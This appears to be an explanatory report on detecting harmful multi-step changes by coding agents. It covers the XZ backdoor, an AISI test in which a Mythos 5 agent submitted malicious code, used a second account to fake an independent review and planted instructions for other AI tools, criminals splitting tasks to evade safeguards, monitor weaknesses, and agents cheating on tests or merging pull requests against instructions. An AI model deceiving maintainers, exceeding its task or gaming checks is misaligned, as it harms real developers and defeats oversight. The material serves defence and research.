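XZ Utils is a free set of data compression tools, and many Linux systems include its library. Two releases in 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer that bypasses the normal login. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the releases to late February and 9 March. The backdoor affected SSH, which administrators use to log in to computers over a network.

The person responsible, using an account in the name of Jia Tan, had contributed to the project for more than two years and earned enough trust to become one of its maintainers. In *Re*, a reply to the first public notice, Liguori (2024) pointed out that the culprit clearly had access to the signing key, which certifies that a release comes from the project, so Liguori would not trust the project's older releases either. Code review normally protects a project from contributors it has reason to doubt, but here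 the person responsible was one of the people who decided what to accept and publish.

Andres Freund, the engineer who found the backdoor, announced it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). He reports that one part was only in the release archives, the packaged files that Linux distributions download and build. The rest was in the public repository, but not as readable source code. The part in the archives activated the part in the repository, so neither would have done harm alone. This is close to the formal definition of a harmful sequence, except that one of the two parts never appeared in a diff. Even a reviewer who read every change in the repository would have needed to inspect the release archives to find the part that activated the backdoor.

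The damage also occurred in a different program from the one under review. Freund explains that SSH does not use the XZ library directly, but that Debian and several other Linux distributions modify SSH to work with another component that depends on the library. To foresee the danger, a reviewer of XZ would have needed to know how other people combined it with their own software.

Some later changes were easier to see. The first release caused errors and crashes on some systems, and the same person then made changes to work around them. Each could pass for an ordinary bug fix, and the person's messages about the "fixes" on various mailing lists would have reassured anyone who read them at the time. Once Freund knew about the backdoor, the changes and messages became evidence of who was responsible. Because the activity had lasted several weeks and included those messages, Freund thought a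 stolen account was the less likely explanation.

Freund found the problem while investigating slow SSH logins, not while reviewing XZ. He had noticed that logins on a development version of Debian used a lot of processor time, and that a tool for finding memory problems was reporting errors. In his test, a login attempt that should have failed in about 0.3 seconds took 0.8 seconds. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the delay to the XZ library. Freund says he is not a security researcher or a reverse engineer (someone who works out what a program does without its source code).

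By then the first affected release was about five weeks old. Freund wrote that Linux distributions had not yet widely adopted the two versions, and that most of those that had were using them in pre-release systems. The discovery therefore came early enough to prevent most of the possible damage, but it depended on one person looking into a half-second delay.

### The University of Minnesota patches

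Reviewers did better with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the project a few deliberately flawed changes to study whether its reviewers would accept them. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, believed the university had started doing this again. He asked the community to stop accepting changes from the university and to re-examine all its earlier ones.

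The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which represents kernel developers, published a report on 5 May 2021 covering the experiment and all known kernel changes by the researchers that the project had previously accepted, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately flawed code reached the main version of the kernel. The board concluded that developers had caught or ignored every invalid change and that the review process had worked as intended.

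This is a success for code review, but we can't tell whether a reviewer would have recognised the flaw in a change that was kept out of the kernel only because nobody answered it. There were also only a few changes, each tested separately. Reviewers did not have to connect work from different months or suspect a maintainer they had trusted for years.

TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that, in the re-examination of older changes, Kroah-Hartman reverted 37 of more than 150 that university developers had submitted over the years. Reverting a change doesn't prove that it was dangerous, but LWN describes the university's submissions as including unintentional bugs. Reviewers had presumably accepted some ordinary mistakes, even though they kept out the few deliberate ones.

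The review and repairs also took a lot of labor, with more than 80 developers helping, or roughly one for every two changes. The kernel has an unusually large community of experts, and they did this work after a public scandal. Few projects would be able or willing to do the same for every contributor.

The developers could at least identify most of the changes they needed to check because they knew which university the authors belonged to, but the first list was incomplete. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) calls the board's findings comprehensive except for four changes that a visiting student on the team had sent from an email address the board had not included. The statement doesn't suggest that these changes were malicious. But reviewers who group changes by author can miss some if they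 don't know all the accounts an author uses.

According to LWN, the board recommended that the university review changes internally before sending them to the kernel community. This makes sense because colleagues at the university could have found out what the changes were for. Kernel reviewers had the code and the submitters' description of it, but no access to the research plan.

### The Claude Mythos 5 test

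In July 2026 an AI agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project whose developers had no connection with it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was testing whether the agent could find a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network. The agent used Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to cybersecurity work. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody had told the agent to deceive people. The agent had open internet access, and AISI had deliberately switched off Anthropic's filters against misuse. The agent wrongly concluded that compromising the project would help it complete its task.

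According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), an AI agent submitted a pull request that combined a working bug fix with malicious code and spent 34 hours trying to get it merged. Unlike in the XZ backdoor, all the code needed to cause harm was in one pull request, and anyone could read it.

According to AISI's summary, a human maintainer caught the code and refused to approve it. Later in the report, AISI mentions a member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, drawing on Reuters reporting, identifies this person as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Demir warned the maintainer, who confirmed that the code was malicious and closed the pull request. The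 maintainer seems to have acted on Demir's warning, so we don't know whether the maintainer would have noticed the problem without help.

Demir was not an assigned reviewer either. CybersecAsia reports that he came across the change while looking through GitHub projects to improve his programming portfolio. Open-source software benefits from such chance discoveries, but maintainers can't plan for them.

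The agent disputed the warning, altered the code, and used a second account to claim that an independent review had found nothing wrong. Demir told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI and had begun to doubt his own conclusion. He settled the matter by running the code in isolation and using Claude to help evaluate it, which was a much better test than counting the accounts on each side. A second opinion is useful only if it is independent, and a reviewer often can't tell that from an account name.

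Someone who opened the pull request after the agent edited the code might have found less to object to than Demir had, because the diff would show only the newest version. The public discussion still recorded that a reader had seen something malicious in an earlier version.

Much of the agent's activity took place outside the pull request. AISI found that the agent had researched the maintainers, sent messages to real people, and left instructions meant to manipulate other people's AI coding tools. Demir found one of these manipulation attempts in another of the same developer's projects while he was investigating the change. He had a reason to look there because he already suspected the author, and what he found made the change harder to explain as an accident.

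Some of the activity also carried over between test runs. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Someone who read the record of only one run could therefore have missed where an account came from or what happened to it afterwards.

AISI had records of all these runs but no monitor designed to follow them in real time. The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. By then, a student who could see only public pages had challenged the code. AISI reports no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the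 margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later examined how the agent had justified its behaviour. It found that Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, for reasons that did not support this conclusion. For example, the agent treated a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human developers use such assistants.

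The researchers tested whether better information would have stopped the attack by recreating the situation in a simulation that could not affect anyone. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

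Järviniemi and colleagues tested six other models in the same way, and five of them also frequently attacked after stating, in answer to a separate question, that doing so would cause harm. Code reviewers often deal with doubts by asking the author, but if the author is an agent, a sensible answer may not show what the agent will do when it returns to its task. The results come from variations on a single incident, though, and the researchers note that instructions about the limits of a task would usually be in the original prompt rather than in a summary.

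The incident isn't a reliable estimate of how often agents behave like this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. But the conditions were unusual. Internet access was open, the filters were off, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI adds that most of the 19 actions it catalogued, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model, came from a single line of activity by one agent. The Hacker News therefore describes the difference between the two models as a count rather than a rate.

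Newer models may also behave better. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the situation with its newer models and found that they began the same attack far less often. Some of that improvement could come from models recognising that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this partly explains why Claude Opus 5.5 did better in their own simulations.

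### Criminals' logs and an espionage campaign

In the Mythos 5 test, nobody split a harmful aim into routine requests. The evidence that people do this with coding agents comes from cases with no pull request to review.

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published findings on criminals' use of AI coding tools on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, the researchers studied logs from criminals' computers that ran tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The criminals had split malicious projects across several sessions and files, in pieces small enough that no single request appeared harmful. Talos concluded that the models' safeguards had not provided much protection, and found the same pattern across different models and products.

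These logs record what criminals did with the tools, rather than sequences that researchers designed for a benchmark, so they show that the problem exists outside the laboratory. They reveal less about why the criminals divided the work. The magazine presents the division as a way of defeating safety controls, and for some of the criminals it probably was, but others might have divided projects simply because agents work better on small tasks.

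The people giving the tasks also owned the results, so they had no reason to ask for an independent review. The model received only some of the requests in each session. Cisco Talos could read many of them together, but only afterwards and only because the hackers had accidentally exposed the material online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos' newsletter issue *why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* mentions agent configurations among the things that attackers left behind.

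Criminals who leave their records where strangers can find them may not be typical. Axios describes hackers of all skill levels using AI, which suggests the sample was not limited to beginners, but more careful groups may organise their work differently. The published accounts also don't give the share of harmful requests that models refused, so we can't use the logs to calculate how often safeguards fail, even for this group.

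Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more organised operation, in which attackers used Claude Code to help them break into other organisations' systems. They gave the agent individual parts of the work without the context that would have shown their purpose. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the agent carried out 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

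Here the harm came mainly from what the agent did on other people's computers. The victims were not reviewing a change to their software, so better code review would have given them nothing to reject. Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which investigates misuse of the company's models, identified and disrupted the campaign.

An AI provider can notice harmful work spread across tasks more easily than a code reviewer can, because it can compare requests from different sessions. But it may not see what the customer does with tools other than its own models. It also may not know whether a computer's owner has agreed to a security test, which matters because a security company may legitimately ask for many of the same technical tasks as an attacker.

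The espionage report is the best available source for what happened on Anthropic's service because it comes from the company that investigated the activity. But the 80–90% figure is the company's own estimate and depends on how it counted the work. If a person chose the targets and made a few important decisions, those decisions could matter much more than their share of the work suggests.

### Cases that nobody has found

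We can't tell from these cases whether code review usually fails or whether someone usually notices in time, because we know only about the cases that people discovered. The XZ Utils backdoor made logins slower, and the criminals in the Talos study exposed their own logs. An attack that left no such traces would be less likely to become known.

A miss rate would have to include the harmful sequences that nobody has found. If people eventually discover a share *p* of all harmful sequences, and *k* are now known, the best simple estimate of the total is *k*/*p*. With four known cases, that estimate is about five if *p* is 80%, but 200 if *p* is 2%. We can't tell from the cases themselves which value of *p* is closer to the truth.

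The number of known cases also depends on how thoroughly people have searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 records and announced three incidents in July 2026. It then found a fourth incident, from January, in relevant records that the scan had missed.

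Anthropic next widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly reassuring about those records, although a scan that finds the incidents its designers already know about could still miss an unfamiliar kind. The search also relied on a central archive of what the agents did, which open-source projects don't have. A maintainer repeating the search would usually have only the finished changes and whatever the contributors had written about them.

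Selective reporting can also make code review look worse than it is. A maintainer who rejects a suspicious change may close it without telling anyone, and one who finds a planted flaw may assume it was a mistake and ask for a fix. These successes would normally get far less attention than a backdoor in software that many companies use.

The University of Minnesota experiment avoids part of this problem because the researchers knew which flawed changes they had sent, including any that reviewers missed, so the total was known, as in the controlled experiments with reviewers. But a handful of changes is too few to give a useful miss rate. If a project stopped all five harmful changes it received, its true miss rate could still be 45%, because at that rate it would have about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of stopping all five.

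## Tests of monitors that read an agent's whole record of actions

AISI and Cisco Talos could work out what agents had done because records of the agents' actions survived, though Talos read them only afterwards. A monitor reads the same kind of record automatically, and can do so while the agent is still working.

Code review starts from the finished diff, which for the ticket company's time-zone change would be forty new lines. The agent's record would also contain the developer's request, each tool call (an instruction to run a command, edit a file or use some other service), the results, and anything the agent tried and undid. Some harmful actions never appear in a diff. For example, an agent can send a file to another computer without changing the code base. A monitor can also stop an action before it takes effect, whereas code review begins only after the agent has finished.

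### Detecting divided tasks

Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 records of exchanges between a user, an agent and the agent's tools. In 1,164 of them, the user splits a harmful aim into three to thirteen requests, typically seven, and the agent carries them out. Half of these records also have harmless requests mixed in. Another 583 contain only ordinary tasks. Most of the rest concern prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email, divert the agent from its task.

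The agents run commands, search the web, send email and handle files, and nobody submits a change for approval. The records therefore test whether a monitor can recognise divided work in general, not specifically in software projects.

Most of the monitors were language models that gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10 as each message arrived. A monitor flags the record when a score reaches a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 configurations, which differed in what the monitor read and what it judged. They compared detection rates with false alarms capped at 10% of harmless records.

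As a monitor, Google's Gemma 4 caught 78.4% of the divided tasks when it read only the agent's current message and 95.6% when it read the full history. In the second case, it also judged the overall aim of the tasks instead of the agent's latest action. When it read the full history but judged only the latest action, it caught 94.3%, so most of the improvement probably came from the history. Mixing in harmless requests lowered Gemma's detection rates by only one to five percentage points.

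### When the first flag comes

A flag anywhere in a harmful record counts towards these detection rates, even if it comes after the harm is complete. Pramod and colleagues therefore marked a harm window in each record. It opens at *E*, the message in which the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes at *X*, the step that carries out the user's overall aim. If *t* is the first message the monitor flags, the flag is well timed when:

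*E* ≤ *t* ≤ *X*

In one record of 72 messages, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and completes the user's aim at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68 because the draft harms nobody until somebody sends it. The median window is much shorter, at 10 messages.

If a monitor raises a flag after the window, it is too late to get stolen data back. If it raises one before the window, the agent has not yet done anything harmful, and whoever investigates may find only preparation with a plausible innocent use and let the agent continue.

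The table gives the results for Gemma. For the first two columns of figures, the researchers chose the best threshold for each measure after seeing the results. For the last two, they set the threshold beforehand, using 58 harmless records they had put aside.

| What the monitor read and judged | Flagged at any point | First flag in window | First flag in window, preset threshold | First flag too early, preset threshold |
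|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, for the agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 43.5% |
| Full history, for the overall aim | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% | 88.8% |
| Full history, for the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% | 74.0% |
| Passages selected from the full history | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 52.0% |

The monitor design with the highest detection rate had the worst timing. The design with the best timing picked out suspicious passages in one step, then scored them in a second step without access to the rest of the record.

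An organisation has to choose its threshold before it knows which records are harmful, so the preset figures are more realistic. With preset thresholds, the monitor that reads the full history to judge the latest action also loses its timing advantage. Its threshold happened to be too sensitive, raising false alarms on 13% of harmless records. But when the researchers repeated the exercise with 500 random choices of records to set aside, it still did worse than the monitor that saw only the current message.

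Using a different model didn't solve the timing problem. Monitors built on ten models read the full history and judged the latest action. Their first flag was in the window for between 43.2% and 56.2% of the harmful records without added harmless requests, even with the best threshold for each monitor.

Almost all the badly timed flags were early, and many of them were still useful. The monitor that judged the overall aim often flagged the user's request one message before the agent committed to it. When the researchers counted only its scores for the agent's own messages, its in-window rate rose from 16.6% to 41.0%. Of the 21 early flags they inspected from three designs, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a forged document, 2 were on steps that were already harmful, and 1 was a mistake.

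All these early flags were on records that turned out to be harmful, and blocking the agent at that point would have prevented the harm, so the remaining 83.4% is not a miss rate. The edges of the window are also uncertain, because an AI model chose where each window opened, and a model from another company chose exactly the same message in only 27 of 40 records.

Simple rules also have timing problems. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor made of 847 text-matching rules on 9,429 records of coding agents' work. The monitor caught 86% of the harmful records, but only 23% of those alerts came soon after the agent went wrong, which was no better than random timing.

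### What a monitor should read and judge

Judging an agent's actions rather than the whole conversation also helps a monitor tell whether the agent obeyed a prompt injection. The prompt injection records contained the hidden instructions whether or not the agent obeyed them. The full-history monitor was barely better than chance at telling the two cases apart when it judged the overall aim, but it caught 99.7% of the agents that obeyed when it judged the agent's latest action.

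Pramod and colleagues also altered copies of the harmful records so that the agent refused at the point where it would first have committed to harm. The monitor that judged the overall aim flagged 95% of these copies. It gave the refusal message an average score of 9.3 out of 10, apparently because a refusal that mentions fraud looked like confirmation of fraud. The monitor that judged actions flagged 47% of the copies, always before the refusal.

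Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent was about to stop. That makes sense if the monitor's job is to block harmful actions. An AI provider might still want to know about a user who had asked for several parts of a fraud, so the right way to count these flags depends on what the monitor is for.

Giving a monitor more to read can make it less accurate. *Back to Basics* (2026) notes that coding agents' records can be very long on difficult tasks. It uses the same two-step design of selecting passages and then scoring them, and adds hints that connect steps involving the same file or other item. These hints could help with harmful sequences, where two related steps may be far apart.

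The monitor in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations because they might lead the monitor to allow something it should block, and the results of the calls because they might contain hidden instructions.

Adding both made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for, so the user's requests are worth including.

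### Checking consequences before acting

An agent can also consider the result of a request before carrying it out. In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on about 2,200 requests that described technical operations without stating their harmful purpose. A panel of AI judges had checked that each request would enable real harm.

Checking each step the agent took detected significantly more harm than relying on the agent to refuse the original request, possibly because the steps can reveal consequences that the request left out. Some harmful cases still went undetected, and results varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so a good result in one area may not carry over to another.

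Xu and colleagues also had agents work through a likely series of actions and consequences without executing anything. This dry run achieved a meaningful part of the improvement that step-by-step checks produced, and the agent can recognise a problem before it has done anything irreversible.

However, a dry run can use only what the agent knows. In the earlier example of the nightly copy, an agent could predict that customer records would leave the company, but not who controls the outside server. The requests in this experiment also described whole operations, whereas an agent given only one part of a divided task would have to guess what the user would ask for next.

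*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs each command in an isolated environment, reports the effects before approval, and undoes them if the command is blocked. These observed effects replace the agent's prediction and should be more reliable for changes to files. But the environment has no network access, so the system can't show what would happen once a program contacted another computer.

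### Comparing declared intent with effects

The same command can serve different purposes. An agent that disables part of a test may be running an experiment or hiding a failure. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, require the agent to declare what it is doing. (Monperrus, who wrote *The End of Code Review*, is one of the authors.)

Their system runs a command only if the agent gives a reason and declares which of seven types of action it is taking. Three types only observe, such as collecting information, and the other four change something. The system compares the project's files before and after the command and records the declaration and the actual effects in a journal. If the agent declared that it was only collecting information but a file changed, the system reports a contradiction. The agent can't edit the journal because it is stored outside the agent's work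 area.

*Harness Engineering* (2026) describes how OpenHands, a coding agent system, can ask the model to rate the security risk of each of its own actions. Such a rating is harder to disprove than a claim that a command changed nothing, which can be checked against the files.

Bobadilla and colleagues tested their system on 206 programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Two models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. In 44 of the 49 (90%), the agent disclosed the cheating in its stated reason. One agent wrote that it was inserting the expected answers "to pass the unit tests".

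The comparison with effects contributed much less. It revealed a contradiction in only three runs, and in all three the agent had already disclosed the cheating in its reason. The agents mostly changed code with file-editing tools. The system assigns the type for these tools itself, so the agents had declared no type that the effects could contradict. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest requiring a declared type for these tools too. This would catch agents that misdescribe their edits, but an agent could truthfully declare that it was changing a file and still cheat.

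The 90% comes from two people judging the stated reasons for steps that the researchers already knew were part of the cheating, so it isn't the detection rate a project could expect from reading the journals. Someone who didn't know where to look would have had to read about 7,000 actions across the 400 runs, and might have suspected some honest ones. The researchers also didn't run the same agents without the requirement, so we can't tell how often the agents would have revealed the cheating in their ordinary messages.

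In the other five cheating runs, the agents gave reasons that were vague or only described a problem with the test. These agents had no instructions to conceal anything, and an agent trying to hide its purpose would probably give such reasons more often.

In a harmful sequence of tasks, the harmful aim may belong to the user and not the agent. If a user asks for a routine backup program, the agent can truthfully declare that it is writing one. An investigator would still learn more from the journal than from the diffs, including what each command did and why the agent thought it was necessary, but would have to find the connection between tasks.

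### False alarms in daily use

Pramod and colleagues found that 10% was the lowest common limit on false alarms that most of the designs they tested could meet. They looked at six combinations, running Gemma's three main designs on both divided tasks and prompt injection. At a limit of 2%, five of the six had no usable threshold because too many harmless records received the highest possible score.

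If an organisation ran 1,000 harmless agent sessions a week, a 10% rate would produce 100 false alarms. Investigating them at 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours. Harmful sessions are presumably rare, so nearly all alarms would be false, as in the earlier calculation for AI reviewers.

Companies that use monitors at scale report far fewer alerts. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding records over five months and received about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests. A 10% false-alarm rate would have produced millions. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this is weak evidence that it would catch cases nobody noticed. It checked the records after the fact, so it could not stop an action in progress.

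Anthropic's monitor checks actions before they happen. A quick first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a second stage reconsiders the blocked actions more carefully. On 10,000 real actions from employees' work, the second stage reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. Reserving careful reasoning for the blocked actions also saves money. Pramod and colleagues found that a monitor produced 38 to 113 times as much text when it reasoned step by step, while results improved slightly on one model and got slightly worse on another.

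The second stage also made the monitor miss more dangerous actions. The full system missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. It missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. The two sets contained different kinds of actions, and 52 is a small sample, so we can't attribute the whole gap to synthetic data, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a monitor will do as well in practice as on generated examples. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

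At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 200 harmless actions that need checking has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰), assuming errors are independent. Anthropic makes this tolerable by having the agent look for a safer way to continue after a block. A person normally becomes involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block. At that rate, having a person investigate every block would be very expensive. Automatic retries avoid that expense, but then a block may not lead anyone to ask what the user's requests have in common.

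Having people approve each action is unlikely to work better. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts rejected it only about 5% of the time. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, but the gap is large enough to be convincing for single, obviously dangerous commands. The experiment doesn't show how the testers or the monitor would do with a series of ordinary commands.

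Claude Code's monitor also skips edits to files inside the project, because people can check them later in code review. This is a reasonable way to reduce delays and costs, but it means the monitor does little to catch harm that comes from a combination of such edits.

### Deliberate opponents

Synthetic records can show how monitors differ under controlled conditions, but not how well a monitor would do against someone trying to avoid it. Pramod and colleagues took the requests in their records from a fixed collection, whereas a real opponent could see which requests an agent refused and change the next ones. They write that good results suggest a monitor would catch unintentional breaches of a security policy, but don't show that it would withstand a deliberate adversary.

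The researchers' method of making the records may also have helped the monitors. Gemma wrote all the agent's messages in the divided tasks and invented the results of its tool calls. Gemma could see the user's harmful aim while writing, so the simulated agent behaved as if it understood what the requests were for. An agent that received only the requests might leave fewer clues. The researchers checked for the clues they could think of, but say others may remain.

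Each record also contained every request in the sequence, whereas the criminals in the Cisco Talos logs had spread their requests over several sessions. Even within one session, a monitor can lack part of the history when one agent delegates work to another, because the instruction appears in the second agent's record as if it came from the user. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still be compared with the user's original request.

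## What a review would need to inspect

A monitor can miss a harmful sequence of tasks because its record covers only one session or one agent. Code review has a similar gap, because a diff shows the code but not who asked for it, what else that person asked for, or what the released program will do. A review meant to detect harmful sequences would need several kinds of evidence, which different organisations usually hold.

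| What to inspect | What it can reveal | Who usually holds it | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and their authors | Whether one person asked for several related changes | Project, coding platform, AI provider | Matching tasks to people | Requests made elsewhere, and unstated aims |
| Cumulative diff since a trusted version | How accepted changes work together | Project | Hours of reading | Code that somebody added and later removed |
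| Data flows and permissions | Who can now read or send data | Project | Writing down what the project intends | Harms that nobody thought to list |
| Build scripts, dependencies and release archives | Differences between the reviewed code and the released program | Project, build service, package registry | Rebuilding, comparing, false alarms | Harm already in the reviewed code |
| Files that instruct coding agents | An agent's standing orders and permissions | Project, developers' computers | Reviewing plain text as carefully as code | Whether the agent obeyed |
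| Session logs | Commands, abandoned attempts, stated reasons | Developers' computers, platform, AI provider | Privacy, storage, reading time | Work outside the logged sessions |
| Run-time effects | Files and computers that a program really uses | Whoever runs the program | Isolated test systems | Behaviour that the test doesn't trigger |
| Identity and independence of approvers | Whether a second person made the decision | Platform, approvers | Separate accounts, staff time | Collusion and careless reading |

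No project could inspect all of this for every change, but the cheap records can help it decide when to open the expensive ones.

### Requests and the combined change

The ticket company could link every code change to the task that prompted it and list the tasks that each person had given to agents. If several of one person's tasks concerned the customer database, a reviewer would notice without reading any code. The list would take little effort to keep, but it depends on accurate records of who requested each task and who did the work.

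Those records can omit an agent's involvement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models wrote all the code for a computer-checked proof. Only 28.4% of its 2,778 commits had an agent's account name or a note naming an agent as co-author. The project's history attributes the rest to people, partly because early sessions ran under their users' accounts. A label can also disappear when a change is merged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that this creates a "confident but incomplete history". A later reader may take the missing label to mean that a person wrote the code.

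The reviewer also needs the cumulative diff since a version that somebody inspected carefully. Starting from a recent version keeps the diff short but may leave out the early parts of a harmful sequence of changes. It is reasonable to compare each release with the last one and occasionally compare versions much further apart.

*Who Approved This?* describes a startup where an AI agent folded seven related changes into an eighth in 58 seconds. An engineer had already approved all eight separately, but the company's rules required a new approval before the combined version, with 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, could enter the main version. The engineer approved it 34 minutes after the agent finished. The records don't show whether the engineer studied how the parts worked together or relied on having seen them before. When a rule requires a second approval, the reviewer also has to know that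 the second review is meant to check how the parts work together.

Static analysis can trace some of the data that passes through a combined change, but it does worse when the harm depends on who is allowed to do what. A project can help by listing its sensitive data, who may read it, and which outside servers may receive it. A reviewer could then check the trusted version and the current one against the list. In the nightly copy example, somebody would have to justify adding the outside server to the list, even if the code for it had arrived over several months.

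### From source code to released software

Reviewers read source code rather than the built program that users run. The XZ Utils backdoor needed a part that was only in the release archives, so a review that covers only the repository can miss the harm. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which separate parties build the program from the same source and compare the results bit by bit.

Companies seem much readier to scan code than to check that the program they release matches it. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) examined nine companies and found average adoption of 97% for automated security scanning, but only 3% for reproducible builds, 17% for producing signed statements about software, and 18% for monitoring the build process.

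People who install software can also check its origin, though this causes false alarms. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested a rule in pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages. The rule refuses a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. It blocked 1.6% of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. One security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of the 16 blocks among the most-downloaded packages.

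The rule could flag an attack only if an earlier release had stronger evidence, which was true of 17.5% of the attacked packages in the study. A stricter rule raised an alert whenever the signer's full identity changed. It flagged 75.8% of packages with at least two suitable releases, largely because the identity included the name of a branch or release, which changes in ordinary work.

Waiting before installing a new release is simpler. Santos-Grueiro calculates that refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases from past attacks. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, and it works only if somebody else discovers the problem in time. A one-day delay would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks.

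### Files that instruct coding agents

Many projects contain files that specify how coding agents should behave, which tools they should use, and what they may do without asking. An edit to such a file can affect everything the agent does afterwards without changing the program's own code.

*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) divides the files that need attention into those that start commands, those that instruct the agent, those that connect it to outside services, and extensions that add other people's code. Malware scanners often miss harmful ones because they are valid text or settings files. One file that directed an agent to steal passwords and keys went undetected for nearly two months. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra work for Google, which sells the AI analysis they recommend, and their few chosen examples don't show how often scanners miss such files. Their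 advice is still sound. A project should specify which of these files it permits, review them before they merge, and give agents no more access than they need.

The files don't show whether an agent followed its instructions. *Who Approved This?* describes an agent that was told to do research and take no action, but merged two pull requests. The startup's technical lead wrote 45 standing corrections for agents over about two and a half weeks. A technical control fully enforced only three of them, and 35 existed only as text. A reviewer therefore needs to check an agent's actual permissions as well as its instructions. Some settings may be on a developer's own computer, where the project's reviewers can't inspect them.

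### Session logs and run-time effects

A reviewer can use a session log to understand a puzzling change, if the log still exists. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes the link from its agent's commits to their logs as permanent. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, according to *Who Approved This?*. A harmful sequence can take far longer than that, so a project has to keep copies of the transcripts to compare tasks over a year.

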